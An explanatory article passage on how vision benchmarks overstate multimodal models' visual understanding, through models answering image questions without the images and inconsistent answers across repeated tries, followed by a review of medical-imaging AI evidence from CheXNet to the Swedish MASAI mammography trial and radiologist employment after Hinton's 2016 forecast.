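The team then measured how much mirages could contribute to test scores. They ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on six public benchmarks, with and without the pictures. MMMU-Pro has university-level questions in 30 subjects, Video-MMMU and Video-MME use video, and VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM cover radiology, microscopy and general medicine. For each model and benchmark, the team calculated

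mirage score = (accuracy without pictures / accuracy with pictures) × 100%.

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without any pictures. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

The formula makes no allowance for lucky guesses, which can be common on multiple-choice tests. On the 1,730 four-option questions of MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 got 829 right without pictures, or 47.9%, and 76.0% right with them. Its mirage score is 47.9/76.0, or 63%. But choosing at random would score 25%. If g is the score from random choice, the share of above-chance accuracy that survives is

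(accuracy without pictures − g) / (accuracy with pictures − g) = (47.9 − 25) / (76.0 − 25) = 45%.

The table applies the same correction to GPT-5.1's results on two of the medical benchmarks, which have five options per question.

| Benchmark | Without pictures | With pictures | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
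| MicroVQA | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |

About half of the model's above-chance accuracy therefore didn't depend on the pictures. That share is smaller than the original score suggests, but it is still a serious fault in tests of visual understanding. MMMU-Pro had already removed questions that text-only models could answer.

The correction matters most for VQA-RAD, whose questions in this study all had yes-or-no answers. A model that scored 90% with images and 50% without them would have a mirage score of 56%, even if the wording of the questions gave it no help.

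Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without pictures was greater than the gain from adding them. This is almost inevitable on a yes-or-no test, because guessing already scores 50% and pictures can add at most 50 points. Their data also contain two exceptions, both from Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without pictures and gained 36.7 points with them, and scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM and gained 39.9 points.

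A model may answer correctly without the picture because it has learned which diseases are common, because the wrong options are implausible, or because the test questions were in its training data. Gemini 3 Pro did better on two benchmarks when the request named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something specific to them.

GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks in the table when it was told that the picture was missing and that it should guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works differently when it assumes there is a picture. It may also have put less effort into a guess. Either way, benchmark makers who ask a model to guess will fail to find some of the questions it can answer without a picture.

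### A text-only model and a chest X-ray test

ReXVQA is a collection of about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 of the questions and their answers. On held-out test questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that referred to features of X-rays it had never received.

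The result shows a fault in the question set and little about the radiologists' skill. The model had learned in training which answers tend to go with which wording, which would not help a doctor read an actual X-ray. The radiologists had not been trained on the question writers' habits. A multimodal model that outscores radiologists on these questions may be relying on the same patterns, so its score alone does not show that it is better at interpreting X-rays.

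### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. They first test all the models being compared without the pictures, and delete each question that at least one model gets right. They then compare the models with pictures on the remaining questions. With three models, this left only 23% to 26% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA.

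Lucky guesses account for much of this loss. If three models guess independently among four options, the chance that all three are wrong is (3/4)³, or 42%. The method would therefore delete 58% of the questions even if their wording contained no clues. With five options it would delete 49%.

With pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% on the 428 questions left in MMMU-Pro. It had answered none of them correctly without pictures, so the pictures clearly helped. On the questions left in MicroVQA, it scored 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random choice. It may still have used the microscope images. The method keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, so a model that relies even partly on the wording can score below chance.

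The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, which the team takes as a sign that guessing had distorted the original order. But the new order on MMMU-Pro depends on a gap of 1.1 points, or about five questions.

### Blacked-out objects and invented images

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (May 2026) tested seven models with downloadable weights on three benchmarks. When they removed the pictures entirely, every model's score fell almost to chance, which complicates the claim that models can do without pictures. The main benchmark, POPE, asks questions such as whether a picture contains a baseball glove, and the wording offers few clues to the answer. The high mirage scores from Stanford may therefore depend on the choice of benchmarks, although the two teams also tested different models.

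The models' accuracy fell only slightly when Lan and colleagues blacked out much of a picture or mixed it with noise. To find out which part of the picture mattered, the team then took pictures that contained the object in question and blacked out only that object. The largest model, Qwen3-VL-32B, answered "yes" for 96% of the original pictures and 90% of the altered ones. When a black rectangle hid the object and its immediate surroundings, the figure fell to 74%.

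Some of these answers are reasonable. A glove-shaped black patch on a baseball player's hand probably is a glove, and a person might say so too. A harder test replaced the object with something unrelated, so that "yes" was always wrong. Six models still answered "yes" for 27% to 63% of these pictures. They had used the picture mainly to identify the kind of scene and what such scenes usually contain.

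Lan and colleagues also gave the models "unknown" as an answer option. With no picture, six of the seven models never chose it, and the seventh chose it 11% of the time. This supports the Stanford finding that models rarely indicate that a picture is missing.

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, June 2026) suggests that mirages have two different causes. A model may answer from the question's wording alone, or it may behave internally as if it had received a picture. The researchers gave models each question with and without its picture and labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the two replies agreed and used similar words. They then trained simple classifiers to predict this label from the model's internal activity while the picture was present.

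On VQA-RAD's radiology questions, the basic classifiers were right about 75% of the time for one model and 72% for the other, compared with 50% by chance. Classifiers that used only the words of the replies scored 62% and 59%, so the models' internal activity held some information that was missing from the words.

The team also measured how much the wording helps, by comparing the probability p that a model gives the correct answer a* after the question Q with the probability after a blank prompt, Q₀, such as "What is the answer?":

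PHI = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | Q₀).

For the smaller model, PHI averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro. With natural logarithms, this means the wording typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely. On VQA-RAD the average was −0.41, so the wording made the correct answer less likely. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that models answer MMMU-Pro partly from the text but invent images for VQA-RAD. If so, rewriting questions to remove clues would fix only the reliance on text.

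They offer this as a hypothesis, and the evidence is correlational. The label is also imperfect because, when an X-ray shows healthy lungs, a model that uses the image can give the same reply as one that ignores it and reports healthy lungs by default.

Another way to prevent guessing is to use pictures that contradict expectations. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, used an image generator to produce scenes such as a black banana and a boat in a bathroom, and wrote 4,698 five-option questions about them. They had to discard questions that gave away the answer, such as one about the colour of "the green tiger". The best model scored about 60%, compared with 96% for people. Such pictures show whether a model can answer from the image when it contradicts expectations, but they are rare in everyday use, where the same expectations usually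 help.

### Right once and right every time

A model can use a picture and still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026 by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, tested this by running 18 models on 544 easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original "seed" question and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. Of the 544 prompts, 316 include pictures and 228 are text only.

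Each model answered every prompt six times. If c of the n = 6 answers are correct, the two scoring rules are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The first is the probability that at least one of k answers drawn from the six is correct, and the second is the probability that all k are. When k is 1, both equal c/n, the ordinary accuracy on a single try. To score a whole family for consistency, the team multiplies the pass^4 values of its four prompts, which gives the probability that 16 answers are all correct.

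Suppose a model answers each of the four prompts in a family six times and makes one mistake. Its single-try accuracy is 23/24, or 95.8%. The three prompts it always answers correctly each have a pass^4 of 1. The fourth has C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, so the family scores 33%. A second mistake on the same prompt would lower this to 1/15, or 7%. Under the rule that requires only one correct answer in 16, the family would score 100% in both cases.

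The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their average fell to 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be correct. The table also includes Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best model on the test, and the lowest scorer.

| Model | Single try | Same prompt, 4 of 4 | Whole family, 16 of 16 | Vision families, 16 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
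| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 4.1% |

GPT-6.2 Astra hardly varied from one try to the next. It missed about one prompt in 40, usually on every try. Each family has four prompts, and about one family in 13 contained a miss. If its mistakes had been spread at random over all its answers, it would have got 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶).

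Kelly and colleagues conclude that models rarely fail for lack of ability, because the leading ones got at least one answer right in nearly every family. This standard is generous, since a model that always fails one of the four prompts still scores 100%. On average, about half of the lost consistency came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries.

### Where the easy questions went wrong

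Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the prompts included a picture. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). An AI model assigned these causes. A second model's labels matched in 84% of the cases and put almost the same total under perception.

More reasoning before answering helped much less with pictures than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its consistency rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

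The scores do not measure how often models fail on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they applied a similar rule to the variants. Most of the pictures also came from an image generator. Of the 18 models, 16 came out after the team had finished collecting prompts, so the selection did not target them directly. But questions that earlier models got wrong may well be harder than average for later ones too.

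People also compare less favorably with the models than the title suggests. Four people tried each seed question, and the team dropped questions that fewer than three of them solved. People answered 90.8% of the remaining seeds correctly, a lower rate than the five best models achieved on single tries. Nobody tested people on the variants or on repeated attempts. If someone with 90.8% accuracy answered all four prompts in a family once, and the mistakes were unrelated, all four answers would be right only 68% of the time.

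People and models differed more in the kinds of mistakes they made than in the total number. Among all 315 candidate seeds, people did best on vision questions and worst on mathematical and rule-following ones, where they had no calculator and often made slips. For the models, the order was reversed.

### Judging what a picture implies

Models did much worse on a test published a month earlier. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 522 questions about things that a picture or short video implies but doesn't show, such as what happened a moment earlier or whether a car would fit into a gap. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest of 25 models, with 53.6%, while 20 people scored 93.1%. In a later ranking by Scale Labs, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was slightly ahead with 55.4%, but both models' scores have a margin of error of about four points.

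One question in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) is whether two more white books would fit on a crowded library shelf. The expected answer is yes, because they would fit in the existing gaps. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra had three tries apiece, and every one of their answers was no.

Elorian made the benchmark with Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models. Elorian builds visual models, so it has a commercial interest in evidence that existing models are poor at vision. In its announcement, Elorian claims that most models lack fundamental visual skills, which is more than a test of implied information can support.

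The benchmark avoids the main fault the Stanford team found. Without pictures or video, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%, which gives a mirage score of 12%. The models had to answer in their own words, and an answer counted only if it met every point people had listed for that question. Claude Opus 5 marked the answers, and two models from other companies agreed with it on more than 95% of the answers they checked.

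The human score is harder to interpret. The published figures imply 486 correct answers to 522 questions, so the 20 people appear to have divided the questions among themselves so that each was answered once. If so, sampling error is only about two points either way, far too little to explain a gap of nearly 40. But the score does not show how much individuals differ. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that such comparisons need more rigorous and transparent human baselines.

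The selection of questions also favoured people over models. Reviewers accepted only 15% of the 3,466 proposed tasks and dropped any on which they could not agree. Dropping those tasks was necessary because each question needed a correct answer, but it removed the questions on which people would have scored worst. On social questions, such as what someone in a video intends, Guo and colleagues say the results measure agreement with the annotators' judgement, since nobody asked the people shown.

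### How one model can score 97% and 54%

GPT-6 Astra was right on 96.8% of single tries in Humanity's First Exam and 53.6% in Humanity's Sixth Sense. Both figures can be correct because a model can be good at finding what is in a picture and poor at working out what follows from it. Most picture questions in Humanity's First Exam have a short answer that a person can point to, such as the number of mugs. The reviewers for Humanity's Sixth Sense rejected any question that a sharp close-up would settle.

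GPT-5.1's score of 76.0% on MMMU-Pro reflects both what the model could get from the pictures and what it knew about the subjects. Both are useful to someone who wants an answer. The score is misleading only when a company or newspaper presents it as a measure of vision alone.

The number of questions also affects whether a user sees mistakes. If a model is 96.8% accurate, someone who asks it five questions has about an 85% chance of seeing no mistakes, assuming the mistakes are unrelated. An automated process that sends the same model 1,000 questions of similar difficulty would get about 32 wrong answers on average.

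These scores also don't measure what models can do with tools. Kelly and colleagues allowed no tools, and Guo and colleagues' main results come from models that answered directly. When Guo's team let models inspect the material again in many steps on 388 of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 41.2% to 57.7%, and GPT-6 Astra had the best result at 59.3%. Across the four models tested this way, errors about which object, person or role a picture showed fell from 181 to 147, but errors in which a model thought objects lined up in space because they overlapped in the picture only fell from 102 to 101.

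## Medical imaging: from test scores to clinical trials and jobs

The best-known forecast about machines that read medical scans came from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three builders of AlexNet. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said of the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, at the Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference in Toronto in 2016. The New Republic quotes him as calling it "just completely obvious that within five years" deep learning would do better than radiologists, and the podcast Data Skeptic adds his qualification that "it might be ten years". *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that is "already over the edge of the cliff but hasn't yet looked down". The economist Joshua Gans, who attended, remembers that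 nobody on stage with Hinton objected, not even two other leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton.

Hinton revised the forecast in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The Decoder quotes his newer view that AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy". The longer of his two deadlines, which the online discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* dates to November 2026, has now passed.

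The 2016 remark combined a claim about accuracy with a claim about jobs, and these need different evidence. Researchers can test whether software matches doctors at reading one kind of scan by giving both the same stored images. To find out whether the software improves care, they have to compare patients treated with its help to similar patients treated without it. Whether it replaces radiologists depends on accuracy, pay, law and the demand for scans, so researchers can settle that only with employment figures.

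### CheXNet and four radiologists

The claim about accuracy seemed to gain support within a year. In November 2017, *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) reported that a network detected pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". The Stanford team included Andrew Ng, who had helped to lead Google's cat project. They started with a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software had extracted the labels for these X-rays from the radiologists' original reports, without anyone re-examining the images.

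For the comparison, four Stanford radiologists with between 4 and 28 years of experience labelled 420 X-rays. The team scored everyone with the F1 measure, which combines precision P, the share of a reader's positive calls that are correct, with recall R, the share of true cases that the reader finds:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

This formula requires a correct answer for each X-ray, but the test's only labels came from the readers themselves. The team therefore treated each reader's labels in turn as correct, scoring the network against the four radiologists, and each radiologist against the other three and the network. If one reader marks m X-rays as pneumonia, another marks n, and both mark k of the same ones, the formula reduces to 2k/(m + n). Two readers who each mark 50 X-rays and agree on 20 of them score 0.4. CheXNet's score therefore measures its agreement with radiologists, and only indirectly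 how well it finds pneumonia.

The network scored 0.435 and the average radiologist 0.387. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.005 to 0.084, so it only just excluded zero. One of the four radiologists scored 0.442, slightly above the network.

F1 is the same whichever of two readers counts as the truth, so the published averages also imply how well the radiologists agreed with each other. They scored about 0.37 against one another on average, lower than their average score against the network. A network that had learned the typical opinion of many radiologists from their reports would do well on this measure, even on X-rays where that opinion is wrong.

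The test conditions also differed from a hospital's. The radiologists saw only front-view X-rays and knew nothing about the patient. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged both limits and noted that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view. The result is fair evidence that a network could label isolated X-rays about as consistently as four specialists, which was impressive in 2017. It does not support the broader claim in the paper's summary, which left out the test conditions, as did the subtitle of Microsoft's ImageNet paper.

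Multimodal models need particular caution here, since a text-only model has beaten radiologists on written questions about chest X-rays that it never received.

### The same network in other hospitals

CheXNet's 420 test X-rays came from the same collection as its training images. External validation tests a system on data from places that supplied none of its training data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports external validation of a rebuilt CheXNet, using 158,323 X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

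They measured accuracy by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the rate of true alarms against the rate of false alarms at every threshold. It equals the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | Test on NIH | Test on Mount Sinai | Test on both, pooled | Test on Indiana |
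|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but no more than 0.805 on X-rays from either source alone. The pooled score was higher because an X-ray's origin was a strong clue to its label. Pneumonia was labeled on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's.

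Zech and colleagues report an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test for a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. When a rule gives only two scores, its AUC is the average of the share of positive cases that get the high score and the share of negative cases that get the low score. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH, which gives (0.92 + 0.80)/2 = 0.86.

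A network could easily learn the rule. When the team trained one to name the source of an X-ray, it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH's X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was the small metal marker that technicians place in the corner to show left and right, but most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish X-rays taken in the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a mistake. The researchers noticed only afterwards that the two used scanners from different manufacturers.

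To confirm that the networks exploited such clues, the team built training sets that differed only in how they divided the pneumonia cases between the two sources. When 5% of the pictures from each source showed pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled pictures and 0.732 in Indiana. When the shares were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the shortcut raised the AUC to 0.899 on pooled pictures but made the network worse at detecting pneumonia in Indiana, where the AUC fell to 0.641.

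Performance fell significantly in three of the five comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the test there could have missed a real decline. Mount Sinai's labels also counted cases where a radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, which accounts for part of the difference in pneumonia rates.

An AUC of 0.815 can still mean many false alarms. At a threshold set for screening, the network trained on both sources found 38 of Indiana's 39 cases but also flagged about 2,900 of the 3,768 X-rays without pneumonia.

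External validation can miss shortcuts. Zech and colleagues point out that many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the tube that doctors inserted to treat it. A network that detects the tube could score well in any hospital that treats the condition the same way. It would be useless in an emergency department, where the patients who most need a diagnosis do not have a tube yet.

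### What 81 studies concluded, and how they were designed

CheXNet was one of many such comparisons. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomised studies published up to June 2019 that compared deep learning with at least one expert at reading medical images. The abstracts of 61 studies described the software as at least comparable to the clinicians, and 23 of those called it superior. Only two abstracts reported that it was not superior.

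The study designs were much weaker than these conclusions. Only nine studies were prospective, meaning that the researchers planned the test before gathering the cases, and only six of those took place in a working clinic. The typical study compared the software with four experts. Nagendran and colleagues judged 58 of the 81 studies to be at high risk of bias, most often because they had too few patients or a faulty analysis. None of the 23 summaries that claimed superiority mentioned a need for prospective trials. Seven papers suggested that doctors could already use the software, but only two of them reported prospective tests in real conditions.

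Some of the 81 systems may have been as good as their makers thought, since a high risk of bias does not prove that a result is wrong. But the results are easy to misread because disease was common in many of the test sets. In the median set, 44% of the images showed it. Suppose software flags 90% of people with a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of people without it (its specificity). Among 1,000 images of which 440 show the disease, it raises 396 true alarms and 56 false ones, so 88% of its alarms are correct. In a screening programme where 10 in 1,000 people have the disease, software with the same sensitivity and specificity raises 9 true alarms and 99 false ones for every 1,000 people, so only 8% of its alarms are correct.

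Nagendran and colleagues found only two completed randomised trials, which assign patients by chance to care with or without the software. One tested a system that diagnosed cataracts by itself, in 350 children in China. In an earlier non-randomised test, the system had got 98% of diagnoses and 93% of treatment decisions right. In the trial, it got 87% and 71% right, while senior consultants got 99% and 97% right. The other trial had a better result. It tested software that only pointed out possible polyps to doctors during a colonoscopy. Doctors using it found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 29% of patients, compared with 20% without it.

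### Two thousand papers on COVID-19

During the pandemic, many teams worked quickly with whatever images they could find. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for papers that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. They found 2,212 from the first nine months of 2020, of which 415 appeared to present a relevant new model. After reading these in full and checking whether the methods were documented well enough to assess, they kept 61. They concluded that none of the 61 models had potential clinical use.

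The best-performing network designs for diagnosing COVID-19 from X-rays had reported accuracies between 88% and 99%, but these scores did not reflect problems with the data. Some training sets used X-rays of adults for the COVID-19 cases and X-rays of children for the healthy ones, and a network can tell those groups apart by ribcage size. Other papers used public collections that anyone could contribute to, so nobody could be sure that the patients had the disease. One team reported an external validation without realising that the collection contained their training images.

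Only 13 of the 61 papers attempted external validation. Roberts and colleagues rated 54 as having a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and the other seven as having an unclear risk in at least one. Thirteen papers published their code.

Their verdict covers only the evidence in these papers, which run to October 2020, and does not prove that no network can recognise COVID-19 on a scan. But it does show that a reported accuracy of 99% means little when nobody has checked what distinguishes the two sets of pictures.

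### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness that early treatment would prevent. In Thailand, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists elsewhere. Patients waited up to ten weeks for a confirmed result, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. Google's network was about 90% accurate in the laboratory and could produce a result in ten minutes.

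Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. The developers had designed it to reject blurred or dark photographs before making a diagnosis. This was a sensible precaution, but it worked badly in busy rooms with poor lighting. MIT Technology Review (2020), in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, reported that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. The clinic had to send those patients to a specialist on another day, even when the nurse thought the eye looked healthy. Slow internet connections delayed the remaining images. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

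Beede and colleagues studied the clinics' work and did not measure the network's accuracy, though Engadget's headline suggests that its accuracy had collapsed. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured accuracy in 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. A separate panel of retina specialists supplied the reference diagnoses.

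| Vision-threatening disease | Google's system | Regional retina specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |

For every 100 patients whose sight was in danger, the software missed about 9 and the specialists missed about 15, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The software did at least as well as specialists on this one task, with photographs from ordinary clinics, so the doubters had been too skeptical about it.

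The study provides less evidence about care. Every patient received the software's reading, so there was no comparison group, and nobody measured how many people kept their sight as a result. A specialist also reviewed every image as a precaution. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, including those with unusable photographs or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease. A commentary in the same journal, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), noted that slow connections and camera problems still had no validated solution.

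### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence on care comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the trial's main result in The Lancet in January 2026. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women to either usual or AI-supported screening. In usual screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, so at least one radiologist still read each mammogram.

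According to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), earlier reports from the trial showed that the software reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and that screening with it detected 29% more cancers. Detecting more cancers isn't necessarily better, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which screening misses and which are found between rounds or within two years of the last one.

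The group sizes in the table come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the rest of the table comes from Gommers and colleagues.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |
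| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with ordinary screening. The ratio of the rate with the software to the rate with ordinary screening was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the trial narrowly met its aim. Since the interval also includes 1, the trial did not establish that the software reduces interval cancers.

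ecancer reported that AI-supported screening "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, credited its product with contributing to a 12% reduction in interval cancers and 27% fewer aggressive ones, according to Femtech Insider. The rates in the trial correspond to about 82 interval cancers with the software and 93 without. If the two kinds of screening were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in 41% of such trials. For the aggressive types, a similar calculation gives about 11%. The reductions may be real, but the trial was too small to show that they are.

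The difference in sensitivity is statistically firmer, but it also needs interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with the software and 262 without, a difference of 76. If all 76 would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, there would have been about 76 fewer interval cancers, but the actual difference was about 11. Most of the extra cancers must therefore have been ones that would have appeared later or not at all. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for the earliest, in-situ kind, which is more often harmless, and this suggests that many of the extra cancers were worth finding. Later screening rounds should show whether the group with the software then has fewer cancers, but only much longer follow-up could show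 whether fewer women die.

Even interpreted cautiously, the MASAI result is a substantial success. Radiologists did far less reading and found more cancers, with no more false alarms and no appreciable increase in missed cancers. The result applies to one product used alongside radiologists in one national programme. MASAI did not test the software reading mammograms alone.

### Radiologists' numbers and pay

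Hinton's forecast about jobs has failed. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an estimate by Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in one year, according to a survey by the medical website Medscape. A recruitment platform counted 7,469 advertised radiology jobs in May 2026, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days.

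The Radiology Business article *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has expanded its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400. The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over the next 30 years.

The Mayo Clinic is one famous hospital and may not be typical, and a count of job advertisements can include the same vacancy twice. Growth of 10% in a decade is only about 1% a year, so the high pay is probably due more to a shortage of radiologists than to rapid hiring. Still, none of these figures fits a profession that was about to disappear.

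Some articles on the anniversary of the forecast used evidence that is irrelevant to it. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, a commentary by Jones and Patrick O'Donnell (2026), reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has roughly 600 fewer radiologic technologists than a labour market of its size would normally have. Technologists operate the scanners, so software that interprets scans would not reduce the need for technologists, and might increase it by making scans cheaper.

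### Why accurate software need not reduce jobs

It is tempting to conclude from the radiologists' prosperity that the software does not work. But employment depends on several things besides accuracy. Suppose the number of scans grows by a factor v, reading takes up a share r of radiologists' working time, and software saves a fraction a of that reading time. If the rest of their work grows in line with the number of scans, the number of radiologists needed changes by the factor

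v(1 − ra).

If the number of scans rises by 40%, radiologists spend half their working time reading scans, and software halves that reading time, the factor is 1.4 × (1 − 0.25) = 1.05. Hospitals would need 5% more radiologists even if the software worked as its makers promised. These numbers are invented, but Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that demand for health care has risen as Americans have grown older and more of them have obtained insurance. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and, in some specialties, carry out procedures.

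Medicare and Medicaid, the large US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan's interpretation only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, so even software that never made a mistake could not take over the task completely. It is also unclear who would be liable for a diagnosis the software missed.

Accurate software does not always save time. Curtis Langlotz, one of the researchers behind CheXNet, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that programs for detecting abnormalities can slow radiologists down because someone has to check for false alarms. He sees more benefit in software that drafts reports. Rad AI, which sells such software, says it saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift. Detection software can also save work if a screening programme uses it to decide which scans need a second reader. In MASAI, this reduced reading by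 44%.

The employment figures therefore do not show whether Hinton was right about accuracy, and the clinical studies support only part of his claim. Software has outperformed specialists at finding one eye disease in photographs and has helped radiologists find more breast cancers. Neither result shows that it outperforms radiologists across the many kinds of scans and diseases they deal with, which is what he implied in 2016.

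His advice about training went further than either forecast, since a doctor who relies on software still has to notice its mistakes. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) warns of "never-skilling", in which trainees who always see the software's answer first fail to develop their own judgement. She suggests that they interpret each scan before seeing that answer.

Training also takes so long that a mistake about timing has serious consequences. The doctor writing in The New Republic was in the third year of college when Hinton spoke, and was still in the second year of hospital training in October 2024. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have started to fall in the mid-2020s, when hospitals were already struggling to fill posts.

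## What a benchmark score can support

Hinton's forecast about radiologists generalized from networks' success on particular image tests to a whole profession. The weak point in such an argument is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability people claim it measures. An accurate score can still be poor evidence for the claim a company or newspaper bases on it.

### Can a fixed set of pictures stand for vision?

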